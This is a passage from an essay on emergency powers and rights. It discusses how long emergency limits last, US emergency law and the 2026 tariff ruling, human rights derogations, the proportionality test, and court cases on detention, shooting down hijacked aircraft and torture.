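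Wartime limits often end. Posner's review of Mary Dudziak's *War Time* mentions that wartime laws in the United States remained in force for a few years after the Second World War, which is a delay rather than a ratchet. Some writers see a ratchet that favours liberty. *Justifying Wartime Limits on Civil Rights and Liberties* (2013) describes what it calls the orthodox view, that Americans support presidents who trample on liberties in a crisis, then feel remorse and grant civil rights generously. The apology to interned Japanese Americans fits this view, though it came more than forty years after the camps. Posner and Vermeule reject this optimistic ratchet too.

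Posner and Vermeule (2004) also argue, in *Emergencies and Political Change*, that the changes that last may be good ones. They credit the American Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves, the Depression with social security, and the First World War with helping women win the vote. They say emergencies can free a country from an unjust status quo. This is a fair correction to the assumption that whatever survives a crisis must be bad. But it is in tension with their earlier complaint, because it concedes that crises do leave permanent changes. It also groups new freedoms with new powers over people. Americans kept emancipation by amending the Constitution, after public argument and votes in the states. Few emergency limits have had to pass a test like that to continue.

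### How a president can keep an emergency open

American law on declared emergencies contains a mechanism of the kind Posner and Vermeule said was missing. In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest declared by Roosevelt in 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, which ended the powers based on these emergencies and let both houses end any future emergency by a simple majority vote, without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overturn executive decisions this way. Congress then amended the Act so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

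If every member votes, 218 representatives and 51 senators can pass a law giving a president emergency powers, but overriding the president's veto of a law taking them back requires 290 representatives and 67 senators. So a president with the support of 34 senators can keep a power that everyone else in Congress wants to withdraw. Congress protected itself against this ratchet in 1976, but the protection lasted only seven years, which answers the objection that people who feared a ratchet would guard against it.

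In 2019, for example, Donald Trump declared an emergency on the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund fully. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it after taking office in 2021.

### The tariff case of 2026

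Justice Neil Gorsuch stressed this problem in a Supreme Court case about tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which largely replaced the 1917 law in peacetime, lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and imposed tariffs on nearly every country, which reached 145 per cent on most Chinese goods. These were hardly catastrophes of the kind Bostrom has in mind, but the case affected self-government because the Constitution gives the power to tax to the elected Congress.

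The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorize tariffs. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under the Act are still open. The first dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, which began in 1979 and ended when Iran released the hostages in January 1981. Roberts also repeated a warning, from a 1952 opinion, that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

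Amar and Mazzone (2026), in *The Future of the "Major Questions Doctrine" and Executive Power*, quote Gorsuch's explanation of why courts should read such laws narrowly. An employer can withdraw authority from an agent who goes too far, but a president can veto a law that would withdraw his. Amar, who had made the same argument in a brief to the Court, finds it compelling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that Congress has other ways to restrain a president, above all its control over spending. Amar and Mazzone consider this a clumsy tool, since a president can do a lot of damage before the next budget, and a government shutdown is a blunt way to object to a single policy. They are right about the practical difficulty, but presidents don't always veto laws that withdraw their authority. In April 2023 Biden signed a resolution ending the national emergency over COVID-19, although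 his administration had opposed it.

Judges have resisted presidents of both parties. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected Biden's use of a different emergency law to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. In the Yale law blog Notice & Comment, Elena Chachko defends these rulings and proposes that courts should presume that a broad emergency law grants no new power over a matter that a more specific law already covers. This would direct presidents seeking tariffs to laws with caps and deadlines, such as one that allows a surcharge of at most 15 per cent for 150 days.

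The 2026 ruling decided what a president may do in an emergency, but not whether drug trafficking or a trade deficit is one, or when such an emergency ends. Before the ruling, Trump had declared an emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, he dropped the tariffs after the ruling but left the emergency in place.

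### What the statistics can show

Political scientists have compared many cases, because a single one can't show how often emergencies damage democracy. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. The 2021 journal version gives the figure as 75 per cent. Both are relative increases, so if 5 in 100 democracies would ordinarily erode in a given year (an invented figure), a 59 per cent increase would make it about 8.

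A state of emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline and can also make it worse. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) calls emergencies "ideal tools" for eroding democracy because they look constitutional. But a leader who already means to weaken the courts has an obvious reason to declare one, and a coup attempt or an insurgency could cause both the declaration and the decline.

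After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's government declared an emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, and held a referendum that greatly strengthened the presidency. When the emergency ended in 2018, parliament put several of its powers into ordinary law, much as France had done. This suggests that the emergency accelerated Turkey's democratic decline. But the government was already jailing journalists and purging the police before the coup attempt, so Turkey would probably have become less democratic anyway. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a rapid decline in Hungary that began in 2010, a decade before the government took emergency powers over COVID-19.

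In *Emergencies* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt partly avoid this problem by studying natural disasters, since no government chooses when an earthquake strikes. They found, unexpectedly, that disasters of the same severity kill more people where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic human rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare.

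Unlike earthquakes, constitutional emergency powers are not distributed at random. Countries with weak institutions may be more likely both to write strong emergency powers into their constitutions and to have badly built houses and slow ambulances. *New article on Emergency Powers*, a summary of an earlier study of why countries adopt these provisions, reports that governments that came to power in coups were more likely to adopt them. The study also found that countries hardly ever drop emergency provisions once they have them. A provision that stays in a constitution may still go unused for decades.

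Some governments ignore the rules altogether. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Governments that needed a second chamber's approval also broke them more often than those that didn't, perhaps because a stricter rule is easier to break. Adding requirements may therefore not always make governments behave better.

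COVID-19 was close to a natural experiment because it reached almost every country within months. Nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that half of the governments with such provisions declared an emergency during the pandemic. Others imposed similar limits without a declaration, as Germany did when it closed schools and shops under its ordinary infection law. Counting declared emergencies therefore misses many limits, and comparing countries with and without a declaration may mean comparing two kinds of lockdown.

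The V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg that rates democracies, checked 144 countries between March 2020 and June 2021 for seven kinds of violation, including abusive enforcement, restrictions on the media and emergency measures with no time limit. It reported in 2021 that most democracies had acted responsibly, while nine had committed major violations and 23 moderate ones. It found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths. This does not show that the violations were useless, since governments may have acted more harshly where they expected the disease to be worse. The record also stops mid-pandemic, so it shows which governments set no end date for their emergency measures but not which of them kept their powers.

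These studies make it reasonable to treat a declared emergency as a warning sign. They do not establish that most limits outlast the reason for them, because none of the studies follows individual limits from beginning to end. A study that did this, and recorded who bore each limit and who had the power to end it, would be a much better test of the ratchet.

### When the danger has no end

Compulsory smallpox vaccination is an example of a limit with a natural end. Many countries required it, and people who objected could face fines or lose a place at school. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and the remaining mandates soon ended because there was nothing left to prevent. But scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built a related virus from DNA ordered by mail. This knowledge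 can't be eradicated as the disease was, so limits on sharing it would have no similar end.

Nuclear weapons have posed a danger of this sort since 1945. Walzer thought Britain's supreme emergency was over by the end of 1941, but he wrote in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the nuclear age had made supreme emergency "a permanent condition". This is a problem for his theory because he limited the exemption to imminent threats partly so that it would expire. The American limit on nuclear knowledge has been permanent too. Under a law of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and it stays secret until officials decide to release it. In eighty years the law has not spread to the rest of physics, which suggests that a permanent limit can stay narrow if its subject is narrow.

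Repeated review is the usual safeguard against a limit that lasts too long, but it works badly when the danger is permanent. Suppose a legislature reviews a limit every five years and has a 90 per cent chance of renewing it each time. The limit then has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten reviews. That is an alarmingly high chance of still having the limit after 50 years if the danger passed after five. But if the danger is permanent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that the protection has lapsed by then, and one lapse might be enough for a catastrophe.

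It would be better for the limit to end once there is a defence against the danger. A law restricting work on a pathogen, for example, could lapse once the country had enough of an effective vaccine for everyone. New York's rent controls have a similar condition. They depend on a housing emergency, which the city may declare only if no more than 5 per cent of rental homes are vacant. Officials survey vacancies about every three years, yet the emergency has continued for decades. Many economists think the controls are partly responsible, because they discourage people from moving and landlords from offering homes to rent. A ban on studying a pathogen could likewise prolong itself by preventing the research that would produce the vaccine.

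Some dangers may never have a defence. A government that wants a limit to guard against one of them is proposing a permanent change in how people live, and it misleads them if it calls the limit an emergency measure. The government should justify the limit without promising that it will end. It also matters a great deal whether people could end the limit if they changed their minds. Clarence Willcock helped to end identity cards because he could refuse to show his and argue his case in court, and newspapers could report it. Licensing laboratories leaves these freedoms intact. Under Bostrom's freedom tag, the police would visit anyone who took the device off, and officials who wanted to keep the system could listen to everyone planning to abolish it.

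## What does the law forbid even in an emergency?

A European who refused to wear Bostrom's freedom tag could challenge the police in court. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which binds 46 countries, protects private life. So does the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which more than 170 states have joined. But neither treaty makes privacy an absolute right. The European Convention lets a government limit it by law where necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as public safety.

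The treaties allow states to limit some rights but not others in ordinary times, and to suspend some but not others in an emergency. Lawyers call a declared emergency suspension a derogation.

| Right | Limits in ordinary times | Suspension in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, speech, assembly | Yes, under conditions | Yes |
| Freedom from detention | Only on certain grounds, such as a criminal conviction | Yes |
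| Practising a religion | Yes, for aims such as public safety | Covenant: no. European Convention: yes |
| Life | Narrow exceptions, such as defending someone from violence | No, though the European Convention excepts lawful acts of war |
| Freedom from torture | No | No |

A right that a state may never suspend is therefore not always absolute. Even in an emergency, a state that has joined the Covenant may not suspend freedom of religion, but it may close a crowded church during an epidemic if it meets the ordinary conditions for limiting that freedom. Only a few rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, have neither limits nor exceptions. Free inquiry has much weaker protection. A separate covenant on economic, social and cultural rights obliges states to respect the freedom that research needs, but it lets them limit that freedom by law for the general welfare.

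### Conditions for suspending a right

Article 15 of the European Convention and Article 4 of the Covenant set nearly the same conditions:

- A war or other public emergency threatens the life of the nation.
- The measures go no further than the situation strictly requires.
- They do not breach the state's other duties under international law.

The Covenant also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

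The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) defines an emergency threatening the life of the nation as one that affects the whole population and endangers the organized life of the community. The crisis may be confined to one region, as in Northern Ireland. Judges usually defer to governments on whether an emergency exists, but the European Commission of Human Rights found no emergency that justified the derogation made by the army officers who seized power in Greece in 1967. In 2021 the Court rejected an Armenian derogation made during protests over an election.

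A government that derogates must report its measures and its reasons. It reports to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe under the Convention, and to the other member states, through the UN Secretary-General, under the Covenant. It must report again when the measures end. These reports make the suspension public and let other states object. But governments can easily neglect this duty. *General Comment No. 29* (2001), by the UN committee of experts that monitors the Covenant, records the committee's complaint that it had sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance, while reading a routine report.

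Neither treaty allows a state to suspend the right to life or the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. The Covenant adds several more protections, including freedom of thought and the ban on jailing people because they cannot meet a contractual obligation. The list is only partly based on how important each right is. The committee explains that some rights are included because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. For example, jailing debtors would not stop an invasion or a plague.

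The committee also names acts that Article 4 does not mention but that no emergency can excuse, such as taking hostages and abandoning the presumption of innocence. It adds that after a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident, the ordinary power to restrict movement and assembly is generally enough, so a state has no need to derogate from those rights.

Legal experts meeting in Siracusa, Sicily, in 1984 had proposed stricter and more detailed rules. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists, which helped start the project, believed that governments were using unwarranted declarations of emergency as a main instrument of repression. The resulting United Nations document, the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), requires the state to prove that each measure is necessary and does not accept the state's own judgment as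 conclusive. Economic difficulties alone cannot justify a derogation. The state may never detain anyone indefinitely. When the emergency ends, it must restore every right in full and compensate people who suffered injustice.

These principles do not bind any state, though judges cite them. Their sharpest conflict with the argument from new dangers is about timing. They require an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger" and rule out measures against a merely potential one, while Bostrom wants governments to build protection before anyone knows what the danger is.

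### The proportionality test

When a government limits a right, courts in many countries ask whether the limit is proportionate. The test developed largely in Germany, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* applies it to an extreme case. A law of January 2005 allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The judges went through the test for an aircraft carrying only the attackers:

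1. Is the aim important enough? It is, because the law is meant to save lives.
2. Is the measure suitable? It need only be capable of helping in some cases, and a missile could stop an attack before the aircraft reached its target.
3. Is it necessary? A milder measure that worked equally well would rule it out. Airport checks are milder, but they cannot stop every hijacking.
4. Is the harm proportionate to the gain? The attackers will almost certainly die. But they created the danger and can end it by turning away, whereas the people below usually cannot escape.

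The judges concluded that shooting down such an aircraft could be proportionate, but that the minister should not give the order if debris was certain to hurt people in a densely populated area. The third step resembles premise 3 of the argument from new dangers, that no milder measure would do. In practice, many limits on rights fail at this step, before a court has to weigh the right against anything else.

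The fourth step is the controversial one. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, defends it in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985). He regards most rights as principles that a state must fulfil as far as the facts and competing principles allow. When two principles conflict, the more a measure interferes with one, the more important it must be to fulfil the other. He later expressed this as a formula in which a judge multiplies three numbers for each side: the seriousness of what is at stake (1, 2 or 4), the general importance of the principle (1, 2 or 4), and the reliability of the evidence (1, ½ or ¼).

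Suppose a court uses the formula to assess universal surveillance. The loss of privacy is serious and certain, and the judges give privacy a general importance of 2, so privacy scores 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. The loss of life would also be serious, and the judges give life a general importance of 4, but the evidence for the danger is weak, so life scores 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4. The surveillance is therefore disproportionate. If better evidence raised the ¼ to ½, both sides would score 8, and Alexy would let the legislature decide.

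Alexy's formula gives the most serious harm a score of 4 whether it would kill a thousand people or everybody. He allows finer scales, but these also have a maximum. This is a strange way to treat extinction, but it stops officials from justifying whatever measure they like by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives.

Jürgen Habermas objects in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that this method turns rights into values, which people can have more or less of and trade against one another. A right is supposed to tell a government what it must do. If a court may weigh it against collective goals, Habermas thinks, a "firewall" in the legal order collapses. He also argues that judges have no rational standard for weighing, so they will follow habit or choose arbitrarily.

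The Greek legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis made a related complaint in a 2009 article that asked whether proportionality was an assault on human rights. He thought the language of weighing looks neutral and lets judges avoid the moral question. In 1994, for example, the European Court allowed Austria to seize a film that mocked Christian beliefs, after weighing the film-makers' freedom of expression against the feelings of Catholics in the Tyrol. Tsakyrakis argued that the judges should have asked whether offended feelings can count against free speech at all.

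Alexy answers that people can defend their judgments of seriousness with reasons. Nearly everyone can see that a health warning on cigarette packets interferes only slightly with the freedom to trade, while smoking does serious harm. His answer is persuasive for easy cases like this, but the numbers in the surveillance example are much harder to defend, and changing one of them could reverse the result. Tsakyrakis's complaint is mainly about which reasons are weighed, and a court can exclude improper reasons at the first step and still use the rest of the test. Habermas's objection goes deeper because it applies even when every reason is proper.

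### Detaining foreign suspects in Britain

In *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a case brought by nine detainees, Britain's highest court ruled against detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. It did not need a final weighing of liberty against security to reach that decision. The government could not deport these men to countries where they faced torture, and it could lawfully detain a foreigner for deportation only while it was actually arranging to deport him. It had therefore derogated from the right to liberty in 2001 so that it could keep holding them.

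They first denied that there was an emergency. Ministers had admitted they had no evidence of a particular threat, and no other European state had derogated from the right to liberty. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, ruled against them on this point "not without misgiving". He reasoned that predicting what terrorists will do is a political judgment, and that a government should err on the side of safety. Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He thought that terrorists could kill and destroy without threatening the life of the nation, and that laws like this one were the greater threat to it.

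The judges then asked whether the measure was rationally connected to its aim and went no further than necessary. The evidence was against the government on both points:

- The threat also came from British citizens, whom the law did not cover. Nearly half of the people whom the authorities suspected of involvement in international terrorism were British.
- A detainee could leave for any country that would take him. One had gone to Morocco and another to France, where a real terrorist could have carried on plotting.
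- The authorities had released one man on bail with an electronic tag, required him to telephone a security company five times a day, and restricted his visitors. Lord Bingham saw no reason why such conditions would not work for the others.

By eight votes to one, the Law Lords held that the detention was disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners. They quashed the derogation order. But British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the men stayed in prison until Parliament replaced the law in March 2005. The new law allowed curfews and tagging for suspects of any nationality.

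This was a gain for the detainees, but the reasoning depends heavily on the unequal treatment, so it does not show what the judges would have done if the government had locked up British suspects too. Under the Siracusa Principles, which Lord Bingham quoted, indefinite detention would have been unlawful whoever the prisoners were.

### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

The German judges refused to weigh competing considerations when an aircraft had innocent people on board. Parliament had passed the 2005 law after the attacks on New York and Washington and an incident in Frankfurt in January 2003, when an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled over the banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed safely after about two hours. Six frequent flyers complained that the law let the state kill them for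 being victims of a crime.

The Federal Constitutional Court agreed, relying on the first article of Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. The passengers cannot escape or influence what happens. If the state kills them to save others, the judges reasoned, it treats them as objects and denies them the value that every person has. The judges rejected the main arguments on the other side:

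- Some people argued that passengers accept the risk when they board. The judges called this a preposterous fiction.
- Others argued that the passengers would die anyway. The judges answered that a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left, and that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed. Pilots and cabin crew had testified that a minister would be acting largely on suspicion.
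- The state also has a duty to protect the people below, but it may do so only by constitutional means.

The judges struck down the entire power to shoot down aircraft, even those carrying only attackers, because the constitution at the time did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons against such a danger. The rest of the 2005 law stayed in force.

The judges' reasoning is open to question. They wrote that the state would be killing the passengers as a means of saving others, but the passengers' deaths would not help save anyone, since shooting down the same aircraft with no passengers would work just as well. In this respect the passengers are more like the one worker on the side track than the patient whose organs the surgeon wants. The ruling therefore needs a broader principle, that a state may not decide in advance, by law, that some innocent people will die so that others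 can live.

The judges did not decide whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime, the question that audiences of *Terror* vote on. They also did not decide whether citizens might have to give up their lives to stop an attack meant to destroy the state itself, which leaves room, at least in theory, for something like Walzer's supreme emergency.

### Interrogation in Israel

The treaties leave no such gap in the ban on torture, though courts have based it on different legal grounds. In September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on methods that the General Security Service used on suspected terrorists. Interrogators shook suspects violently, so that the head and neck swung back and forth. They tied others to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads while loud music played, and deprived them of sleep. A government commission had accepted "moderate" physical pressure in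 1987. It relied on the defence of necessity, which protects a person who breaks the criminal law because there is no other way to prevent serious harm.

All nine judges held that these methods were unlawful. Aharon Barak, the Court's president, reasoned that interrogators in the Service had no more power than ordinary police officers, and that no statute let either of them use force of this kind. Necessity could not give them that power, because it is a defence for an individual who reacts to an unforeseen event, and a court judges it afterwards. Officials therefore cannot use it to write standing instructions. Barak conceded that the ruling would make terrorism harder to fight, but thought a democracy must often accept limits on how it fights.

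Barak did not rule out every use of force. An interrogator who faced a true ticking bomb could still plead necessity at a criminal trial. Barak said that parliament could authorize such methods through a law that satisfied Israel's basic law on human dignity. The ruling therefore rests mainly on the lack of legal authority, although Barak also noted that the international ban on torture is absolute.

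The judges had meant the exception to be a defence at trial, but it became a reason not to hold trials. The Service went on using force in what it called necessity interrogations, and prosecutors did not bring the interrogators to trial. In 2018 the same court refused to order a criminal investigation after a member of Hamas said interrogators had tortured him.

### The threat to Magnus Gäfgen

The German kidnapping of 2002 tested whether the absolute ban holds when the police are trying to save a child. Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, suffocated an 11-year-old boy and then collected a one-million-euro ransom. When the police arrested him, they believed the boy might still be alive. Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain, and to have it inflicted if the threat failed. Senior detectives had repeatedly opposed the order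 and suggested confronting Gäfgen with the boy's family instead. The officer told Gäfgen a specialist was on the way by helicopter. After about ten minutes, Gäfgen said where he had hidden the body.

In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had threatened a suspect to try to save a child. It still found that Germany had breached the Convention, because the ban on torture and inhuman treatment allows no exceptions and no balancing of interests, even when a life is at risk. The judges classed the threat as inhuman treatment rather than torture because it was less cruel than the acts the court had called torture in earlier cases, but the ban covers both.

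A German court had already convicted the two officers, but it fined them just €3,600 and €10,800, to be paid only if they reoffended. Daschner later became head of another police department. The European judges called the fines almost token and too small to deter officers in future.

Gäfgen's murder conviction still stood. The trial court excluded everything he had told investigators before the trial but admitted the physical evidence his first confession had led to, including the boy's body. Gäfgen then confessed again in court. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* reports that a majority of the European judges considered the trial fair. Others thought courts should never use evidence obtained this way, according to REDRESS's *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)*, a summary by a group that took part in the case. So the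 absolute ban on threatening Gäfgen did not bring with it an absolute ban on using what the threat had uncovered.

Lawyers continued to debate the ban after the ruling. Ast supports the outcome in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights* but notes that people in Germany and elsewhere still dispute whether the ban should have exceptions.

### Emergency law or open disobedience?

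Lawmakers can respond to cases like these by writing emergency powers into law, or by keeping the ban free of exceptions and dealing afterwards with anyone who breaks it. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed the first approach in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major attack, the president could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature renewed it for about two months. The next renewal would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Opposition members would control the committees that oversee the government, and innocent people it had detained would receive compensation.

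Ackerman's rule is designed to stop emergency powers from outlasting the reason for them. Under it, 21 members of a 100-member chamber could end an emergency that had lasted more than about half a year. Under present American law, 34 senators can be enough to keep one going.

The main objection to Ackerman's plan concerns the first weeks, when the required majority is smallest and people are most afraid. He would let the government detain people for up to 45 days without the evidence the law normally requires. David Cole, an American civil liberties lawyer, objected that this is unjust however soon it ends. The rising majorities limit how long an emergency can last, but they do not protect the people the police round up at the start. Compensation helps, but it also shows that Ackerman expects the government to imprison innocent people.

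Oren Gross, a legal scholar, defended the second approach in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He feared that powers written for emergencies would spread into ordinary law. He would keep the ban on torture, for example, without exception. An official who thought a catastrophe left no choice could break it, but would have to admit this publicly. The public would then judge the official through a jury, an election, a pardon or a law granting immunity. Because officials cannot know the outcome beforehand, Gross expects them to break the law only when the need is overwhelming. His official resembles Walzer's politician with dirty hands, but Gross adds a way to hold the official accountable.

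Daschner came close to this model. He recorded his order in the police file the same day, and a court convicted him. But the case also illustrates the main objection to Gross, that the public may be too forgiving. If the official's victim is a hated murderer and the motive was to save a child, a jury or a minister has little reason to be strict. After a few token punishments, officials could predict leniency, and the uncertainty meant to restrain them would disappear. Forgiveness could also put the state in breach of its treaties, since the European Court of Human Rights requires penalties that deter. And the model doesn't address officials who break the law and keep quiet.

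Gross's approach is better for torture, provided courts impose real sentences, because a legal power to torture would need trained staff and would invite regular use. It works badly for quarantine or surveillance, which thousands of officials have to carry out over months. A public health system can't depend on each of them breaking the law and hoping for a pardon. Those measures need rules made in advance and renewals like those Ackerman proposes.

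### Dangers the treaties did not foresee

The people who drafted the treaties after the Second World War had wars, coups and uprisings in mind. They assumed that the danger would threaten one nation, that its own government would deal with it, and that it would eventually pass.

A pathogen that could spread from any laboratory threatens every nation. Each state may suspend rights to protect its own people, but no international body can declare an emergency for the world or make a reluctant state act. The European Court has also held that a derogation does not justify measures outside the territory it covers. A government that feared a laboratory abroad could therefore restrict its own citizens' freedom much more easily than it could act against the laboratory.

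Lasting dangers also fit the text poorly. In *General Comment No. 29*, the UN committee says that derogations must be temporary. The European Court of Human Rights has never made this an explicit condition, and it accepted an emergency in Northern Ireland that lasted many years. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* argues that states are misusing Article 15 for long periods and entrenched emergencies, and proposes reforms. Ackerman's plan has the opposite problem, because if a danger never ended, a fifth of the legislature could remove a protection that everyone still needed.

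Courts disagree most about dangers that are only probable. The European Court has said that a state need not wait for disaster before it acts, which is more permissive than the Siracusa rule. German judges were stricter in April 2006, when they ruled on a student's complaint about police screening of large sets of personal data. The police were looking for "sleepers", terrorists living quietly until they were needed. Kett-Straub reports in *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional* that the judges allowed such screening only when there is a concrete threat to something important. A general fear of attacks after September 2001 was not enough. One judge dissented, arguing that the security of many innocent people could outweigh the intrusion on the student. On the majority's view, a government could not screen everyone's data merely because science might one day produce a black ball.

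Governments often avoid these difficulties by not derogating. During the COVID-19 pandemic, only ten of the 47 states then in the European Convention system derogated. The others relied on the ordinary power to limit rights such as free movement and assembly, which needs no emergency and has no fixed end. In 2021 the European Court accepted that a state may use this power to intercept communications in bulk, permanently, if independent bodies authorize the interception and supervise it at every stage. It found that Britain's safeguards had been inadequate. A government that wanted the freedom tag would probably rely on the same power. It would then have to persuade judges that cameras and microphones on every citizen were necessary in a democratic society, which should be far harder than defending the interception of messages.
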